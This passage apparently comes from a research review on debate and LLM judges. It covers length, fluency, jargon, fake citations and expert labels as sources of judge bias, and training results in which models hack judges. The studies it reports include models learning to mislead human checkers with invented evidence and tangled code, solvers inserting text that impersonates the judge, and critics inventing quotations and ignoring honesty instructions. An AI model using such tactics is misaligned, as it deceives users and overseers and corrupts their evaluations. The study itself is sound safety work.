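The chatbot appears to beat the baseline until the correction removes the benefit of its longer answers. The correction is fair only if the extra 200 words added nothing of value. If the chatbot wrote more where an instruction called for it, and this improved its answers, the correction may remove some of the credit it deserved. The difficulty term only partly accounts for differences between instructions.

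On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote comparatively short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

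The correction raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), and agreement with people is an imperfect standard here because voters may also favour longer answers. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, later added a similar regression to its own rankings. The regression divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token gap matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

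Length control does not remove every advantage of choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the same model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write at different lengths. Length control can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many wins at equal length. The win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

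Even a perfect estimate of the length effect would correct a ranking but not individual verdicts. In the invented example, the chatbot wins about 64 of every 100 comparisons in which its answer is longer, but would win only 45 at equal length. The regression therefore attributes about 19 wins to length, but does not identify which ones. It makes the same adjustment whether the extra words contain decisive evidence or filler. The method could help researchers compare advocates who write different amounts over many debates, but the judge of one debate still has to read the longer argument and work out whether the additional text supports it.

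## Fluent prose, jargon, citations and expert labels

An argument of any length can also be more persuasive if it is easy to read, uses technical terms, cites sources or carries an expert's name. Each of these cues can indicate quality for a different reason, and an advocate fakes each in a different way, though researchers sometimes group them as authority or polish.

| Cue | Why it can indicate quality | How to produce it without quality |
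|---|---|---|
| Easy reading | People who understand a subject can often explain it clearly | Have a language model write clearly about a false claim |
| Technical terms | Specialists learn the terms along with the subject, and the terms can be more exact than everyday words | Replace ordinary words with technical ones, or make up a term |
| References | The writer may have read the source, and others can look it up | Invent a source, or cite a real one that does not support the claim |
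| An "expert" label | Experts are usually right more often than other people in their field | Add the label |

These cues can conflict. Technical terms, for example, may suggest expertise, but they also make an argument harder to read. Whoever presents the argument to the judge can add an expert label, so even an advocate that writes badly may benefit from one.

### Easy explanations

In an experiment by Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), students thought they had learned more from a lecturer who stood upright and made eye contact. The lecturer's manner did not affect how much they actually learned, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how doctors assess themselves.

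Later experiments had mostly similar results. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues state theirs in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same with online lectures, where fluent delivery also improved students' ratings of the lecturer. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) is a partial exception, because it found that fluency can also affect how much students learn. Fluency may therefore sometimes help people learn, but it more reliably raises their sense of having learned.

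Lectures are only a rough guide to written debates, which have no posture or eye contact. The fluent lecturers also sounded sure of themselves. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues had an instructor give the fluent version of a 22-minute lecture in a "strong, confident, and deliberate" manner, so their comparison can't separate the effect of fluency from that of confidence. Still, a judge who feels that a speech has made everything clear may see no need to ask another question.

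Making arguments harder to read would not be a safe remedy. Some psychologists claim that difficult text makes people think more analytically, but the review of doctors' self-assessment notes that others dispute this. Clear writing also helps judges find mistakes.

LLM judges can miss a mistake even in clear writing. Tapwal and colleagues summarise an early test, Wu and Aji's *Style over Substance* (2023), as showing that language models prefer eloquent but less accurate answers and justify the choice by praising the writing. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a verdict by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two answers to whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Both answers correctly said no, one in formal prose and the other in slang. Claude chose the formal answer for its clear explanation and professional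 tone, and described both answers as accurate. But the formal answer claimed that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". The slangy answer hinted at the same mistake, so the judge may not have picked the worse one.

### Jargon

If people trusted whatever was easiest to read, jargon would always make an argument less persuasive. Bullock and colleagues (2019) did find that jargon increased resistance to persuasion among 650 people reading about new technologies.

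Jargon can also make a weak explanation seem better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon could make scientific explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Participants assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanations. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) gives an example in which the made-up word "plotens" hides a circular explanation. Real words can do the same. "Pepper makes people sneeze because it is a sternutatory" sounds informative, but a sternutatory is just something that makes people sneeze.

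Studies may disagree partly because the explanations they tested differed in completeness. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, found that jargon improved an explanation's perceived quality less when the explanation was more complete. In a debate, the advocate for the wrong answer is likely to have more gaps to fill, so jargon could help wrong answers more than right ones even if both advocates used the same amount.

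That prediction still needs a test, because a reader can find an explanation satisfying without believing it over a rival one. Liu and colleagues asked for verdicts in their detective-story debates, but their estimate of jargon's effect was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a debate, an opponent can also say in plain words what a term means, which would probably expose a circular explanation. A consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has to think to ask what the term means.

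Heavy jargon can make experts seem more competent but less honest and less well-meaning, as *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility* found for medical jargon. Readers found heavy jargon more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in one that gave advice to the public. A judge's reaction may therefore depend on whether the debate seems to be a discussion between specialists or an explanation for the judge.

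*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025), a study of 1,192 people, tried to reproduce the finding that plain language makes readers overrate their ability to judge a subject, but did not. Scientists who avoided jargon seemed more honest and well-meaning, but the study also did not reproduce the finding that scientists who use jargon seem less credible or less expert.

In these experiments, people mostly rated explanations or the experts who gave them. Studies of misinformation more closely resemble a judge facing a wrong advocate, because the claims are false. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (2026) tested false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Pseudoscientific content made the claims more credible and increased people's sense of risk, though the effects were generally limited. Accusing the media, online platforms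 and governments of censorship made the claims less credible. Pseudoscientific content can include more than jargon, so the experiment does not show how much jargon contributed.

### Invented references

Researchers began systematically testing LLM judges for authority bias in 2024. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models as judges. Tapwal and colleagues credit it with revealing vulnerabilities to misinformation, authority cues and attractive formatting, and Ye and colleagues cite its finding that invented references can make LLM judges less accurate.

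Ye and colleagues built on that method in a test of 12 biases. To test authority bias, they took 150 pairs of answers from datasets used to train models on preferences. They had GPT-4 Turbo invent a reference related to an answer, such as a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address, and then inserted it. Six LLM judges compared the answers with and without the reference.

The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict before and after the change:

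RR = (number of pairs with y = ŷ) / (total number of pairs)

Here y is the judge's original verdict on a pair and ŷ is its verdict after the researchers add the reference. A judge that keeps its verdict on 118 of 150 pairs has a robustness rate of 0.787, the rate Ye and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

Some of the 21% of GPT-4o's verdicts that changed when a reference was added would have changed anyway, because the researchers ran the judges with some randomness. They measured this with a consistency rate, which uses the same formula as the robustness rate but compares two verdicts on the unaltered pair. GPT-4o's consistency rate was 92.5%, so about 7.5% of its verdicts would have changed without the reference. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives a rough estimate of the share of verdicts that changed because of the reference.

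| Judge | Same verdict on a repeat (%) | Same verdict after adding a reference (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6 | 66.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 78.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 77.9 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.6 | 1.0 |

With 150 pairs, a robustness rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The references clearly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but may not have affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4 Turbo. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

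The robustness rate also doesn't measure which way verdicts change. If 21 of 100 verdicts change, the rate is 0.79 whether 17 go to the answer with the reference and 4 to the other, a net gain of 13, or 11 go to the answer with the reference and 10 to the other, a net gain of 1. An advocate would learn to invent references only in the first case. Ye and colleagues report that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, so at least some of the changes went to the answer with the reference.

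Web addresses affected all six judges less than books or quotations did. GLM-4's robustness rate, for example, was 0.866 with web addresses, 0.765 with books and 0.758 with quotations. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because web addresses are short and familiar.

The answers in these pairs were often close in quality. Ye and colleagues found weaker biases on mathematics and science questions, where one answer was more obviously better, but they did not test references on those questions. Even when only one answer in a debate is correct, the judge may be unable to tell which one, and could then be as easy to sway as if both were equally good.

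### Labels that name the source

People trust a text more when they think its author is qualified. *Assessing credibility factors of short-form social media posts* varied the details of invented health posts, and people on three crowdsourcing platforms found the posts more credible when the author worked in healthcare or science. More likes and shares had the same effect on two of the three platforms.

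Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how source labels affect two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing, all written by people. A sentence in the prompt attributed each text to a human author, "a human expert in the field", a large language model or an unknown source. The researchers gave the first text in every pair one label and the second another, then swapped the labels in the next run and left everything else the same.

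GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and the second had the unknown label, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift is the difference, 18 percentage points. The researchers also labelled texts as new (2025) or old (1950). The table gives the shift towards the first-named label in each comparison, with a dash where they did not run the test.

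| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for the expert's place is weaker than for the rest, because they tested the expert label with only one judge, GPT-4o, on one set of questions, and never against the human label. They place experts above humans because GPT-4o shifted by 18 points in favor of an expert over an unknown source, and by 7 points in favor of a human over an unknown source.

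The preference for an LLM over an unknown source is the least certain result. Marioriyad and colleagues did not test statistical significance, but with 100 pairs, a shift of 5 points or less cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if only five verdicts changed, all in the same direction, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But all four shifts favour the LLM label, so there may be a small effect.

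The effects of the labels also don't fit a single scale of trust. Gemini's verdicts on stories shifted by 22 points towards a human over an LLM, and by 5 points towards an LLM over an unknown source. On a single scale, the shift towards a human over an unknown source would be the largest of the three, but it was only 6 points. Gemini may have reacted more to the contrast between human and machine than to how trustworthy each source seemed.

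These shifts are differences between opposite labellings, so they have to be halved to compare them with the effect of style in Liu and colleagues' debates. The expert label therefore made an answer about 9 points more likely to win when GPT-4o judged, close to the 8.6 points by which the manipulated speeches moved human judges. The tasks were very different, so the similarity is little evidence about whether people or models are easier to sway. It shows, however, that a single sentence outside the text can affect one judge as much as a rewritten speech affects others.

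The labels never appeared in either judge's reasons, which were about qualities such as a text's clarity or completeness. The prompt asked only for a brief reason, so the omission doesn't prove concealment. But someone reading the reasons to find out what influenced the verdicts would have learned nothing about the labels. Ye and colleagues' judges, by contrast, sometimes gave the invented citations as a reason for their choice. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can present it as a merit, and a reader of the verdict can then see the mistake.

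A model's name seems to have less influence than an expert label. When Ye and colleagues told their six judges which models had written the answers, the judges kept 84% to 88% of their original verdicts. Without names, they kept 86% to 93% when they judged the same answers twice. The largest difference for any judge was about 6 percentage points.

Tapwal and colleagues ran a newer test of labels on the same five small models they had used to test confident wording. They again used two paraphrased summaries by one language model, but labelled one as a language model's and the other as older software's. They report that when judges gave a direct verdict, all the movement in verdicts was towards the summary labelled as a language model's. But their measure is the share of movement in that direction, not its size. If no verdict is a tie, the measure can only be 0 or 1, and a shift of one percentage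 point towards that summary would score 1.

When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, a judge that follows labels should have moved towards the other summary, but the measure fell to about zero. The judges may have reacted to the presence of labels without following what they said. In another condition, the researchers showed the swapped labels first and then revealed the original ones, and the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. But being asked to look again can itself make a model change its answer, and no condition had judges reconsider without new labels. The experiment suggests that these judges' verdicts on near-identical texts are unstable, but it is weak evidence that they trust one source more than another.

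### References that someone can check

A judge that cannot open a reference may still be right to give it some weight. Authors who invent a source in a scientific journal risk being found out, so most claims with a reference there have a real source. A judge that has learned from such writing would reasonably prefer a claim with a reference to one without. On this view, the judges in Ye and colleagues' experiment applied a sensible rule, but the experiment was designed to make that rule fail.

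The rule of trusting claims that come with references works only if references are hard to invent. A language model can produce a plausible reference for almost any claim, and an advocate rewarded for winning has reason to do so if nobody checks. If advocates for right and wrong answers then give references equally often, the presence of a reference doesn't help a judge tell which answer is right, just as a confident tone doesn't help when every adviser has learned to use one.

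Now suppose someone opens one reference from each advocate. The source exists and supports the claim 95% of the time for right answers and 40% of the time for wrong ones. A reference that passes this check should raise the judge's probability that the answer is right from 50% to 70%, and one that fails should lower it to 8%. An unchecked reference should leave it at 50%.

In the science fiction debates, software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge didn't have to check them, although an advocate could still misinterpret a passage or leave out the next sentence. Without such software, a judge in a consultancy gets no warning of a false quotation, because there is no opponent to give one. In a debate, an opponent with access to the source can report that a quotation is false, but if the advocate insists that it is genuine, a judge who cannot see the source has only the two sides' claims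 to go on.

Checking a few references may be enough to deter advocates from inventing them. Suppose an invented reference raises an advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 59%, and an advocate caught inventing one loses automatically. If one of the advocate's five references is invented and the judge checks one at random, the judge catches it 20% of the time. The advocate's chance of winning is then 0.8 × 59%, or about 47%, which is below the original 50%. Under these assumptions, inventing a reference hurts the advocate's chance of winning once the chance of being caught exceeds about 15%.

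A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one. Finding out that a book does not exist may take a minute, but checking what a real book says requires reading and understanding the relevant part. If the source is a technical paper, the judge may not know enough to understand it. An opponent in a debate has a reason to find the passage that contradicts the claim, and quoting it can help if the judge can confirm the quotation.

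## What debaters learn when they are trained to win over a judge

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a style and measured how much it swayed a judge. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can learn any style the judge favours, even if nobody chose that style or has noticed the bias.

### How a small bias grows

Reinforcement learning with a judge repeats the same few steps many times:

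1. The model writes several answers to a question, which differ in wording as well as content.
2. The judge scores each answer, and the score is the reward.
3. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. If the judge scores assertive answers slightly higher, assertive wording becomes slightly more common in right and wrong answers alike.
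5. The next round starts from the changed model.

In a simplified version of this process, the log-odds that an answer uses the favoured style grow by the same amount every round:

log[sₙ / (1 − sₙ)] = log[s₀ / (1 − s₀)] + ηbn

The initial share of answers with the style is s₀, and sₙ is the share after n rounds. The judge's bias, b, is how much the style raises the chance of approval, and η is the size of each training step.

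If 10% of answers are assertive at first, η is 0.5 and the bias is 10 percentage points, then 90% of answers are assertive after about 88 rounds. With a bias of only 2 points, reaching the same 90% takes five times as long, about 440 rounds. In practice, noise can outweigh a very weak bias, and developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which can stop assertive answers from spreading that far.

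The reward can rise during training while the answers get no better. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, with both rates 10 percentage points higher for answers that sound assertive. If the share of assertive answers grows from 10% to 100%, the judge's approval rate rises from 65% to 74%, even though the model is right no more often. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the model had improved.

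Being right is worth 40 points to this model and sounding assertive only 10, so it has a stronger incentive to learn to be right. But an assertive tone works on every question, whereas learning to solve one problem may not help much with the next. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a sign of this when they trained a model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded correct answers, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge makes much the same exploitable errors from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

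Accuracy can also fall. What keeps a model learning to be right is the difference

advantage of being right = P(approval | right) − P(approval | wrong)

If a style raises approval of right and wrong answers by 10 points each, the advantage of being right stays at 40 points. But if a style raises approval to 90% for right answers and 85% for wrong ones, the advantage shrinks to 5 points. Training then rewards accuracy only slightly, and a change that pleases the judge can become more common even if it introduces mistakes.

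### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites Voudouris, Witte and Akata as showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors only if those errors are systematic. If a judge wrongly favours answers that sound technical, a model can learn to sound technical. A judge that decides a fifth of its cases at random gives a noisy reward, but no style of argument will improve a debater's chances in those cases.

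Voudouris and colleagues consider recursive debates, in which the debaters narrow a large question down to one small claim that the judge can check. A judge that is wrong about only 5% of such claims seems safe if the claims come up at random, but a dishonest debater may be able to steer the debate toward a claim the judge gets wrong. If the debater can choose from 20 claims and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that experiments like theirs, in which debaters argue fixed statements, measure a judge's average performance, not its performance on the claims a debater would pick.

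Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows judge hacking in a simple setting. Wang trained small language models to solve school-level math word problems, using another model's verdict as the reward. This judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution's final answer was correct. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

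| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted (%) | Solutions that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

The two smallest judges came to accept nearly everything from a model that had almost stopped solving the problems. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the same model finished at 32% accuracy, so the judges caused the collapse, not the training method. Rewarding correct answers did not raise the small model's accuracy either, so the flat result with the 7B judge may reflect what the model could learn in 150 steps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, but Wang detected no gain when any of the judges supplied the reward.

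The 7B judge was the most resistant, but the share of the small model's wrong solutions it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%. It also accepted a wrong solution from the larger model that gets every step right until the end, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. In the one pairing where Wang compared lengths, wrong solutions that fooled the judge were about as long as those that didn't (186 tokens against 183), so the judge was not simply rewarding length. It accepted fluent solutions that looked like correct ones.

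Kenton and colleagues write that this problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang finds instead that the depth of the hacking was correlated with the judge's own ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations. All of these models are very small by current standards.

### Wrong answers that people approve

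Text that fools an automatic judge might not fool a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect carries over to people. They trained models with 7 billion parameters by standard methods, without instructing them to mislead, and had people check the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. The questions came from the same set as those in the debates of Michael and colleagues, but unlike the judges in those debates, the 35 experienced readers who judged the answers could see the passage. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, which was programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was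 correct, and could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the models without rewards from these evaluators. For the reading task, they trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model that imitated human verdicts Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other used a reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people rely on a few simple tests, and this reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

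| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers that evaluators approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the model was trained, readers approved more of its answers, but its accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, readers were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there cannot come from a change in which questions it missed.

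Wen and colleagues checked whether lower effort or a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Evaluators put in no less effort after the training. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training and ran slightly more tests of their own. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

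The three-minute time limit matters a great deal, however. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. Most readers must have relied on the model's argument and what they could find by skimming. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have too little time to check, which is also roughly the position of a paid rater. People with an hour might have caught many of the errors.

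The trained models won approval through the content of their arguments as well as their tone. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing or selecting evidence, kept its argument consistent and made subtler mistakes in its reasoning. Before training, it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Consistency is normally a reasonable sign that an argument is sound, but training made it less useful to judges.

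On the programming task, the model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code ran a few tests instead, which the programs often passed. A model trained for approval learns whatever hides mistakes from its particular judge, which in this case was hard-to-read code rather than a fluent style.

These mistakes were also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. A probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A similar probe did little better than chance on the models in this study.

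### Training with a critic

The evaluators in Wen's study were in effect judging an open consultancy, with no opponent to point out what the model had omitted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents judge hacking during training.

They used competition mathematics, because the researchers could then measure how often the model was right without using the correct answers for training. The model was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It played two roles, with a different prompt for each:

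- The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
- The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of it.

Both roles can reason privately first. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sees only the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers never updated the judge. On its own, it solved about two-thirds of the problems. The solver initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook it.

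The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in which the judge accepts its answer, and the critic's reward is one minus that share. If the judge accepts the answer six times, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The solver chooses its own answer, so it can try to win by finding the right one. In the comparison condition, the judge sees the solution without a critique and only the solver trains.

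To track the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

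The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more sensitive to hacking than judge accuracy. In an invented example, a judge sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.61. After some training, it accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.33 because it now accepts nearly every answer.

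Without a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver had learned to use authoritative language, take mathematical shortcuts, declare problems flawed and insert text made to look as if the judge or the critic had written it. Such text appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

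Tests with invented references and expert labels had already shown authority bias, but none of the style experiments described earlier had tried impersonation. The solver found it by trial and error. A developer who corrects a judge for every known style cue may therefore still leave weaknesses that only training reveals.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered

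(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it counts several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with correct answers to check against could stop the solver-only training at its best point and lose only 2 points. Without those answers, the developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, because the reward keeps going up.

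Some of this stability may have come from slower training. For the debates, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay hacking even without a critic. A solver-only run at the same reduced rate would show how much of the delay came from the critic.

Another experiment also suggests that the exchange itself helps. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC then held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also answer the critique. With this rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. A rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge.

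Two methods that did not use a critic failed to prevent the solver from hacking the judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the solver learned even faster to exploit it. In the other, the solver had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop its accuracy from declining.

### What critics learn

The researchers added a critic to stop the other player from hacking the judge. In the first debate runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Accuracy would then collapse during training, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

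Word limits solved this problem. Kenton and colleagues ran the debates with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words per critique and reduced the critic's reward when it went over. Accuracy held up at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players. They also recognise that a limit can keep the critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake, which was also a concern about word limits in debates without training.

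Within the limits, the critic mainly used two approaches. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped or left unjustified, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, which rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe many of its other attempts at persuasion as silly and superficial, with heavy emphasis and demands that the judge reject the solution.

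Telling the critic to be honest did not help. In most runs, it was prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it hardly ever conceded. Critics prompted only to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. A solver told to do this learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers were easier to defend.

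With the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on invented quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed them, even though it could see the solution and could have looked for the quotations. When the solver could reply, both sides used emphatic language, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose similar work Kenton and colleagues discuss, found a more severe case. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the solver's accuracy kept rising.

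A solver can keep improving even when the judge rejects many of its right solutions, because training compares its attempts with one another. If a harsh critic lowers the judge's approval of right solutions from 90% to 50% and of wrong ones from 50% to 20%, a right solution is still 30 percentage points more likely to win, so the solver still learns to be right. In Kenton's experiment, solver-only hacking removes this advantage by raising approval of wrong answers towards that of right ones. An unlimited critic can also remove it, since a solver that loses every debate gets the same reward for right and wrong answers.

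The result from Wells and colleagues is preliminary because it rests on single training runs. Accuracy also rose in their runs without a critic, so the critic cannot account for the whole rise. Kenton and colleagues say the solver could already do most of these problems at the start, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Part of the rise may come from the solver learning to work within that limit.

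### Does the opponent protect the judge?

Whether it matters that a critic lies depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to train a good solver, and after training they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. It may even lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. By that standard, the critic in their experiment succeeded, and perhaps the one that Wells and colleagues trained did too.

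A debater that has been useful in training is not necessarily safe to put in front of a judge who must decide whether to trust a particular answer. A critic that attacks every solution in the same harsh tone may be more harmful than no critic, because the tone doesn't help the judge tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a judge who is swayed by it will reject correct answers.

Even in training, a critic can only help if it knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate between untrained models helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code and logic problems, recommends checking for this advantage before using debate to supply rewards, and also checking whether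 the judge uses critiques to verify the solution or simply takes the critic's word. The weakened judge that believed invented quotations was taking the critic's word, and such a judge can be swayed by any style that makes the critic sound credible.

A critic can know the correct answer and still be poor at convincing a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics the correct answers during training, against a fixed solver. The critics learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its mind. Under the ordinary reward, the critic quickly learned to win with long critiques. If misleading a judge is easier to learn than informing it, a critic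 will tend to learn to mislead first, unless the rules block the easiest ways of doing so.

Those rules may be much harder to find outside mathematics. A developer could have noticed the need for a word limit on any subject, because a critic that wins almost every debate is suspicious even without an answer key. But the finding that accuracy held up at 50, 100 and 150 words came from comparing the solver's answers with the correct ones. On a question of policy or research strategy, a critic might win only slightly more often than it should because the judge happens to like its manner, and a developer could not detect this from the win rate alone.

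## Telling judges to ignore style

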